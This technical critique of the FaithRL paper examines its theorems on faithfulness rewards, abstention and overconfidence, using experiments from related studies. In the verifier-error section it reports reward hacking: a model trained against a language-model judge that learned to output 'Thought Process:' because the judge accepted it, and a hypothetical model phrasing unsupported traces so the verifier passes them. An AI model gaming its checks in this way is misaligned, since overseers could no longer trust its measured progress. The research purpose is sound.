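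| Training | Llama: abstains on answerable questions | Llama: answers unanswerable questions | Qwen: abstains on answerable questions | Qwen: answers unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| TruthRL | 11.6% | 16.5% | 17.1% | 8.9% |
| FaithRL | 11.8% | 8.3% | 20.7% | 5.9% |

Training for correctness with GRPO made both models less likely to abstain when they should answer and less likely to answer when they should abstain, which is the opposite of the trade-off in the theorem. For Llama, TruthRL ended with almost the same miss rate as FaithRL, although TruthRL's reward does not depend on whether steps are supported. So an intermediate miss rate is not evidence that a faithfulness objective produced it.

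### The missing equilibrium

A more basic problem with the claim that faithfulness stabilises the miss rate is that the objective never rewards abstaining more than an unsupported guess, since both earn 0. Suppose a model attempts an answerable question with probability $a$, and an attempt is faithful with probability $f$. Its expected reward is then $af$. If $f$ is above zero, the reward rises with $a$, so training pushes the model to attempt the question every time. If $f$ is zero, the reward doesn't depend on $a$, so training on that question leaves the miss rate unchanged. In either case, the rate doesn't settle at a level set by the model's ability.

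Gui and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they count even a lucky guess as a positive chance of reward for correctness, but treat the chance of reward for faithfulness on hard questions as zero. A model that might guess 1991 by luck might also happen to write that the artist was Freddie Mercury and that he died in 1991. This is less likely, so misses fall more slowly. If 30% of attempts are right but only 5% are faithful, and these shares stay fixed, simple policy-gradient training takes six times as many steps to reach the same miss rate under the faithfulness objective. Someone who stopped the run early could easily mistake this slow progress for stability.

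For the miss rate to settle at an intermediate level, something has to push back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, derived such a level for training with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. In their simplest case, the model can adjust its log-odds of answering, $v$, separately for each question. If these start at $v_0$, the penalty has strength $\beta$, and answering earns $m$ more on average than abstaining, training comes to rest at

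$$v^* = v_0 + \frac{m}{\beta}.$$

For the faithfulness objective, $m$ is $f$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 and the model initially attempts a question half the time, so $v_0 = 0$. If 5% of its attempts are faithful, $v^*$ is 2.5 and it eventually abstains 7.6% of the time. If only 1% are faithful, $v^*$ is 0.5 and it abstains 37.8% of the time.

Theorem 4.1 needs this kind of result, but the result would not be specific to faithfulness. The level depends on the original model and the strength of the penalty as well as on ability, and training for correctness would have a similar resting point. Gui and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty in their experiments, so this mechanism could not have stabilised their models.

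A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so whether it abstains on a particular question may have little to do with whether it can answer it. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easier and harder factual questions, penalising errors enough that answering everything lost points on average. On 500 other questions of the easier kind, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the harder questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the harder questions had taught the model to abstain on ones it could answer.

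Bottman and Oblomkov saw similarly extreme outcomes with school mathematics. When their model answered, it was right about 70% of the time. In two runs with a penalty of about 9 for an error, the model ended up abstaining on nearly every problem. In a single run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. FaithRL's models did not collapse like this, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### The theorem has no confidence score

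The theorem defines overconfidence without a confidence score, so none of this concerns calibration in the ordinary sense. About 80% of the answers that the FaithRL-trained Llama gave in the tests were right, with answerable and unanswerable questions weighted equally. If it had stated 99% confidence in each answer, it would have been overconfident by about 19 percentage points, but this would not have changed its reward or counted as overconfidence under the theorem's definition. The paper also reports correct responses and errors, but not calibration error.

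### Does FaithRL follow the faithfulness objective?

Even a sound Theorem 4.1 would say nothing about FaithRL unless the algorithm pursued the same objective. Theorem 4.3 is meant to establish this for $\alpha = 0$, the setting in which unsupported steps get no credit in good outputs and supported steps get no penalty in bad ones. The proof sorts traces into four groups:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
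|---|---|---|
| Reasoning faithful | Training encourages the trace | No effect |
| Reasoning unfaithful | No effect | Training discourages the trace |

Let $S_f$ be the traces that are faithful and right, and $S_h$ the traces that are unfaithful and wrong. With the geometric reward, which is based on the untrained model's correct rate $x_0$ and error rate $y_0$, the proof arrives at an expected update proportional to

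$$y_0\,\nabla P(S_f) - x_0\,\nabla P(S_h).$$

Gui and colleagues conclude that this is strictly consistent with the faithfulness objective, but the gradient of that objective is only $\nabla P(S_f)$. The second term, a penalty for errors, can reverse the direction of training.

Suppose that 30% of Llama's attempts at a question would be faithful and right, 30% would be unfaithful and wrong, and the rest would fall into the two groups with no effect. The faithfulness objective favours attempting the question, since an attempt earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0. With Llama's values on MuSiQue, the update in the proof weighs the same attempt as

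$$0.3 \times 0.328 - 0.3 \times 0.541 \approx -0.064,$$

so it favours abstaining. If the model has no chance of a faithful answer, the first term disappears and only the penalty can teach it to abstain. The term that breaks the theorem is therefore what makes the method cautious on hard questions.

The proof also treats each trace as either faithful or unfaithful, whereas the algorithm judges each step. A right answer with one unsupported step therefore earns no credit in the proof, although the algorithm still credits the supported steps in that trace. After FaithRL training, the verifier accepted 82.5% of Qwen's steps, and the paper gives an average of about 3.5 steps per trace. If errors were independent, only about half of such traces would have every step supported.

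A trace can also have only supported steps and still not meet the objective. For example, a trace that names Freddie Mercury and then goes straight to the answer, 1991, has no unsupported step before the answer, so its step about Mercury gets full credit. But it does not use the whole evidence set, because it leaves out the statement that he died in 1991.

The proof also uses raw rewards, whereas FaithRL normalises rewards within each group of outputs. Suppose seven of eight outputs abstain on an answerable question and one attempts it. The attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for errors. Che and colleagues show that when attempts are this rare, normalisation replaces any penalty with an effective penalty of 1. This favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, whereas the geometric reward sets that threshold at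 about 62% for Llama and 78% for Qwen. If Qwen has a 70% chance of being right, the geometric reward favours abstaining, but the normalised update favours answering before the step weights are applied.

The proof and the algorithm also treat misses differently. Misses earn 0, so they drop out of the proof. In the algorithm, a miss has a negative advantage whenever the group's average reward is positive, but the step weights exempt its supported steps from the penalty. This may help explain the results when Gui and colleagues used the step weights without the geometric reward. Qwen abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 5.5% under GRPO, yet it also became slightly more likely to answer unanswerable ones. Of the reported experiments, this one comes closest to rewarding faithfulness without the geometric penalty, and it made the model worse at telling when to abstain.

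### Lucky guesses and unanswerable questions

The proof of Theorem 4.3 does identify a real advantage in giving no credit to the unsupported steps behind a lucky guess. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on training models for medical reasoning, uses a reward with a gate that denies credit for accuracy to a correct answer with an unfaithful trace. When the researchers removed only the gate, the fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. This supports the idea that withholding credit makes traces more faithful, but the experiment does not test whether models learn when to abstain.

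Rewarding faithfulness can also make a model more cautious than rewarding correctness, provided that training includes unanswerable questions and counts abstaining on them as faithful. Let $u$ be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and $f$ the chance that an attempt would be faithful if the question is answerable. The model then does best to abstain when $f < u/(1-u)$. Under the correctness objective, the same threshold applies to the chance of a right answer. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of being unanswerable, and that if it is answerable, 40% of attempts would be right but only 15% would be faithful. Under the correctness objective, the expected reward is 0.32 for attempting and 0.20 for abstaining. Under the faithfulness objective, the expected reward for attempting is only 0.12, so the model should abstain. (This assumes that faithful attempts are also right, as the paper's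 theory does.) Without unanswerable questions, $u$ is zero and the model does best to attempt everything under both objectives.

The penalty for errors is the other source of abstention. When Gui and colleagues tested the two components separately, the step weights made Qwen abstain on more unanswerable questions only when combined with the geometric reward. The weights seem to help when the reward already penalises errors heavily, though neither theorem predicts this.

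In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a small coding model trained to judge programs stopped giving the cautious verdict when its training included no programs for which that verdict was right. The model was rewarded for calling a program buggy only if it gave an input on which the program failed, while the verdict "correct" earned a smaller reward without any check. Before this training, the model called 80% of correct programs correct. When it was trained on buggy programs alone, it learned to report bugs much faster, but after 30 steps it no longer called any of the correct programs correct. This was a single run on a different task, but a model trained for faithfulness only on answerable questions would likewise have no incentive to keep saying "I don't know".

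## Which assumptions does the link between faithfulness and overconfidence need?

Even without a proof, models whose steps are better supported might be less overconfident in practice. This depends on how evidence relates to answers, and Gui and colleagues make four assumptions about that relationship. They write $\mathcal S$ for a universal knowledge base, $\mathcal E(q)$ for the evidence set of question $q$, $\phi(\tau)$ for the facts from $\mathcal S$ that a trace $\tau$ uses, and $\psi(\tau)$ for its final answer. $A^*$ is the right answer, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of wrong answers, excluding "I don't know".

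| Premise | In symbols | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the knowledge base contains enough to derive the right answer | $\mathcal S \vdash A^*$ | The only document on Freddie Mercury's death wrongly dates it to 1987. |
| Uniqueness: each question has one minimal evidence set | only one minimal $\mathcal E(q) \subseteq \mathcal S$ | Another document gives Mercury's birth as September 1946 and says he died one November aged 45, which also leads to 1991. |
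| Sufficiency: using all the evidence guarantees the right answer | $\mathcal E(q) \subseteq \phi(\tau) \Rightarrow \psi(\tau) = A^*$ | Asked how old the artist was when he died, the model uses the right dates but subtracts wrongly and answers 44. |
| Exclusion: using only the evidence rules out a wrong answer | $\phi(\tau) \subseteq \mathcal E(q) \Rightarrow \psi(\tau) \notin \mathcal H$ | The trace states only that the artist was Mercury, and the model then guesses 1987. |

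When a trace uses exactly the evidence set, as the faithfulness objective requires, sufficiency guarantees a right answer, so exclusion adds nothing. Exclusion matters for traces that use only part of the evidence, and these traces may be especially risky. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Lathkar's finding that, on multi-hop questions, confirming one intermediate fact can make confident wrong answers more common until the evidence is complete.

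The formal version of exclusion also implies that a trace consisting entirely of invented facts never ends in a wrong answer. $\phi$ picks out only facts from the knowledge base, so such a trace uses the empty set, which is a subset of every evidence set. The verifier's actual instructions avoid this problem by requiring it to reject any step that the evidence doesn't support.

Sufficiency conflicts with part of the case for FaithRL. The method is meant to spare traces that cover the evidence but end in a wrong answer, and no such traces would exist if sufficiency held. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports that a search agent lacked a required passage in 66–69% of its wrong answers on MuSiQue, so it had every passage it needed in about a third of them.

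### Is there only one route to the answer?

Gui and colleagues defend uniqueness by saying that multi-hop questions are designed to have a single reasoning chain, but this design doesn't always work. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) discusses a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. A model is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first, but it can skip that step because the documents mention only one person known for a satirical novel.

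MuSiQue was built to prevent such shortcuts. Its creators kept a pair of linked questions only if a strong model did poorly on the later one without the answer to the earlier one. When they repeated this filter with models trained on the finished dataset, 79.0% of the later questions passed, so the earlier fact may not be strictly necessary for about a fifth of them. One of the researchers also checked 50 questions by hand and agreed with the dataset's label of answerable or unanswerable in 45 cases. If some of the other five labels are wrong, FaithRL would penalise right answers or reward needless abstentions on questions like these.

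*REALHOP* (2026) identifies three ways in which a model can still reach the right answer after researchers remove the evidence for one hop: it can recall the answer, find evidence that the annotators missed, or follow surface cues. Only the second is a valid route, but a check against the annotated evidence would not distinguish it from the other two. *ConRAG* (2026) found that valid alternative chains were common and that its scoring, which accepts only the annotated chain, counted them as errors. This mis-scoring did not change the ranking of the systems it compared, but in training it would deny credit to sound reasoning.

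Models also often give right answers without citing all the evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), 50 to 74 percent of answers, depending on the model, were right but not fully cited. Many of these cited only one of two required facts.

### The test on MuSiQue

Gui and colleagues tested sufficiency and exclusion on 39,876 MuSiQue items, using Qwen2.5-7B before and after FaithRL training. Llama-3.3-70B, which was also the verifier in training, identified the traces that met each premise's condition, and the researchers counted how often the predicted outcome followed. The last column of the table shows how often the same outcome occurred across all the model's responses in their main MuSiQue test. That test used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

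| Premise | Training | Traces that met the condition | Premise held | Same outcome among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (answer correct) | Before | 10,288 | 72.9% | 59.2% |
| | After | 15,392 | 91.2% | 75.7% |
| Exclusion (answer not wrong) | Before | 14,355 | 89.5% | 83.7% |
| | After | 10,208 | 96.1% | 94.1% |

The paper reports that the assumptions hold more than 80% of the time. For sufficiency, the figure is 82.0%, which is the average of the results before and after training. Before training, more than a quarter of the traces that used all the evidence failed to give the correct answer.

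The figures may be higher after training partly because the model was familiar with the questions. MuSiQue's training split has 19,938 answerable questions, each with an unanswerable version, for a total of exactly 39,876 items. Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue, so the trained model had probably seen many of the test items.

A more basic problem with exclusion is that any trace ending in "I don't know" satisfies it, because an abstention never counts as a wrong answer. In the main MuSiQue test, Qwen abstained about two-thirds of the time both before and after training. The paper doesn't report how many of the traces in this test were abstentions. If two-thirds were, exclusion held for only about 68% of actual attempts before training and 88% after it. Traces that met the condition avoided a wrong answer only 6 points more often than responses in general before training and 2 points more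 often after it, which also suggests that the condition adds little. The differences for sufficiency were larger, at 14 and 16 points.

The number of traces that met the exclusion condition fell by 29% during training, even though the share of supported steps rose. The paper doesn't explain this, but one likely reason is that the two measurements used different standards. The training verifier compared steps with the evidence set, whereas the exclusion test, as the paper describes it, compared them with the documents provided. For example, a recalled fact that isn't in the documents can pass the first check but fail the second. The model abstained about as often as before, so more frequent abstention can't explain the fall.

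The counts also suggest an upper limit on how many traces met the faithfulness objective. On an answerable question, a trace that uses exactly the evidence set should meet both conditions. If the judge applied them consistently and we set aside the complications of unanswerable questions, at most 10,288 traces met the objective before training and at most 10,208 after. The test therefore gives no evidence that strictly faithful traces became more common, though it doesn't rule this out.

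### Support without calibration, and the reverse

Even if all four premises held, nothing would follow about the model's confidence. Suppose the only document about Freddie Mercury's death gives the year as 1987. The model writes that the original artist was Mercury and that he died in 1987, then answers 1987 with 99% confidence. The documents support every step, but the answer is wrong. If 40% of such documents contain this kind of error, a model that always follows them with 99% confidence will be right 60% of the time and overconfident by 39 percentage points.

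Conversely, a model that invents a newspaper obituary for every singer it is asked about has zero calibration error if it states 60% confidence each time and is right 60% of the time.

Models follow false sources with confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage with the right answer, then added two passages that supported a wrong one. On two question sets, the calibration error of stated confidence rose by an average of 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, while their average confidence stayed about the same. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context could make models change right answers to wrong ones and give them with high certainty.

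### A modest link

Support can still reduce overconfidence indirectly, by making answers more accurate. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. Suppose a share $s$ of a model's traces are supported. Answers with supported traces are right with probability $a$, and the rest with probability $b$. If the model's average confidence is $c$, its confidence gap is

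$$G = c - \bigl[sa + (1-s)b\bigr] = c - b - s(a-b).$$

If training raises the supported share by $d$ and nothing else changes, the gap narrows by

$$d(a-b).$$

With $c = 0.9$, $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.5$ and half of the traces supported, accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. If the supported share rises to 0.8, accuracy rises to 0.82 and the gap falls to 0.08, a reduction of $0.3 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.12$.

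The model could close the gap completely without its traces becoming better supported, by giving 50% confidence whenever a trace is unsupported. Calibration rewards encourage this more directly. In the illustration, calibration improves only because accuracy rises toward the model's fixed confidence, which still doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If that confidence had been 0.75, the same training would have changed the gap from +0.05 to −0.07, making the model underconfident.

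### What has to stay fixed

For the gap to narrow in this way, $a$ must be larger than $b$, and it must stay larger as training produces more supported traces. It might not if easy questions are the reason why support and accuracy go together. Suppose training teaches the model to write supported steps on hard questions, where it still gets only half of the answers right. The supported share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as before, but the accuracy of supported traces falls from 0.90 to 0.75:

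$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{0.8} = 0.75.$$

Overall accuracy stays at 0.70 and the gap stays at 0.20. To show that support reduces overconfidence, an experiment would therefore have to show that supporting a trace makes its answer more likely to be right. A correlation between support and correct answers would not be enough.

A rough calculation from Gui and colleagues' test suggests that the effect may be small. If we count a trace as supported when it uses all the evidence, the share of supported traces rose from 26% to 39% with training. Before training, supported traces led to correct responses 72.9% of the time. If the overall rate matched the 59.2% in the main test, the other traces led to correct responses about 54% of the time. The formula predicts a gain of about $0.13 \times 0.18$, or 2.4 percentage points. The share of correct responses rose by 16.5 points, so most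 of the improvement must have come from higher accuracy within each group. These figures count correct abstentions as well as right answers, and they do not show how confident the model was.

The link also assumes that confidence does not rise along with support. If confidence rises by $e$, the gap narrows by only $d(a-b) - e$. In the illustration, a rise in confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 would leave a gap of 0.17, close to the original 0.20.

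Such a rise is plausible, because writing out reasoning can make a model's answer more predictable without making it more accurate. Training can also raise stated confidence. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with an outcome reward, its accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 47% and its calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.48. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 85% to 95%. Liu and colleagues found that even adding irrelevant passages next to the correct one raised their models' average confidence. A method that fills traces with quotations from documents might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have measured this for FaithRL.

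### How verifier errors shrink the gain

The illustration also assumes that training can tell supported steps from unsupported ones. Suppose the verifier accepts a share $t$ of supported steps and a share $f$ of unsupported ones. With FaithRL's main setting, $\alpha = 0$, a supported step in a successful output gets credit with probability $t$ and an unsupported one with probability $f$. In an unsuccessful output, the unsupported step gets a penalty with probability $1-f$ and the supported one with probability $1-t$. In both cases the difference is

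$$J = t - f.$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same quantity for verifiers that judge whole outputs. With GRPO, the average advantage of good outputs over bad ones is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model of training, bad outputs disappear if $J$ is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. At $J = 0$, training has no systematic effect. As long as $J$ is positive, verifier errors slow learning but don't change the final outcome.

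As a first approximation, the same amount of training with an imperfect verifier raises the supported share by $Jd$ instead of $d$, so the gap narrows by $Jd(a-b)$. The error rates that Mittal and Arike found for judges of single mathematical steps give a $J$ of about 0.82 for o4-mini, and the gap in the illustration would fall to 0.10, instead of 0.08 with a perfect verifier. For DeepSeek-V3.1, $J$ is about 0.65, and the gap would fall to 0.12.

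With enough training, random verifier errors may reduce performance only slightly. In a coding experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score was 0.892 when the verifier made each kind of error at a rate of 5%, and 0.869 when each rate was 30%. The experiment used only one random seed per setting.

Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study, a model trained against a language-model judge learned to output just the phrase "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, because the judge tended to accept it. In another, researchers trained a model with a reward for its reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they reworded its responses.

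Errors of this kind can make support appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose half of a model's traces are supported throughout training and the verifier always accepts 90% of them. If the model learns to phrase its unsupported traces so that the verifier accepts 70% of them, up from 10%, the measured share of supported traces rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as in the illustration. The true share is still 0.5, and the confidence gap is still 0.20. Some of the rise in supported steps under FaithRL could be due to such errors, since the verifier used in training also measured the rise.

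### When nobody has annotated the evidence

Gui and colleagues acknowledge that FaithRL depends on datasets with annotated evidence. The uniqueness assumption is even less plausible in their mathematics tests, which used worked solutions in place of that evidence. For example, someone can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them or by using a formula, and a strict comparison with one solution could reject the other.

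Researchers have tried several substitutes for an annotated evidence set, and each relaxes a different premise. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) evaluates agents that search a network of linked facts. It lists possible paths from the question to the answer, uses a language model to reject those that don't meet all the question's conditions, and merges the rest. The merged set allows for more than one path, but it is no longer minimal, so a check against it would also accept facts from paths the trace didn't take.

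*FaithMed* (2026) rewards steps in medical reasoning according to rubrics that clinicians designed and an automatic process refined. A rubric can be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge does not fix that. If the model instead chooses its own evidence, it can game the check by citing many observations for each claim, which raises the chance that one of them supports it. *MedAgent-R1* limits how much a model may retrieve for this reason.

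Formal logic offers a better substitute, because a program can check whether a step follows from the premises. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checked about 89,000 steps from correct answers by a model trained with only an outcome reward, and 94.6% followed logically. If the share for all answers were as high, a reward for supported steps could raise it by at most 5.4 points. With $a-b = 0.4$, the confidence gap would then narrow by only about 2 points. A stricter check of whether the reasoning was properly grounded failed 10.6% of cases, some because they used valid arguments by elimination or skipped steps.

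Where no formal check is possible, the verifier may have to judge without a reference, and such verifiers can get worse as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a reference-free verifier's rejection rate for wrong responses fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. A verifier that accepts 83% of bad outputs has a $J$ of at most 0.17. If it judged support equally badly, the gap in the illustration would fall only from 0.20 to about 0.18. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest, so a reward based on it would also give the model less credit for sound reasoning on hard questions.
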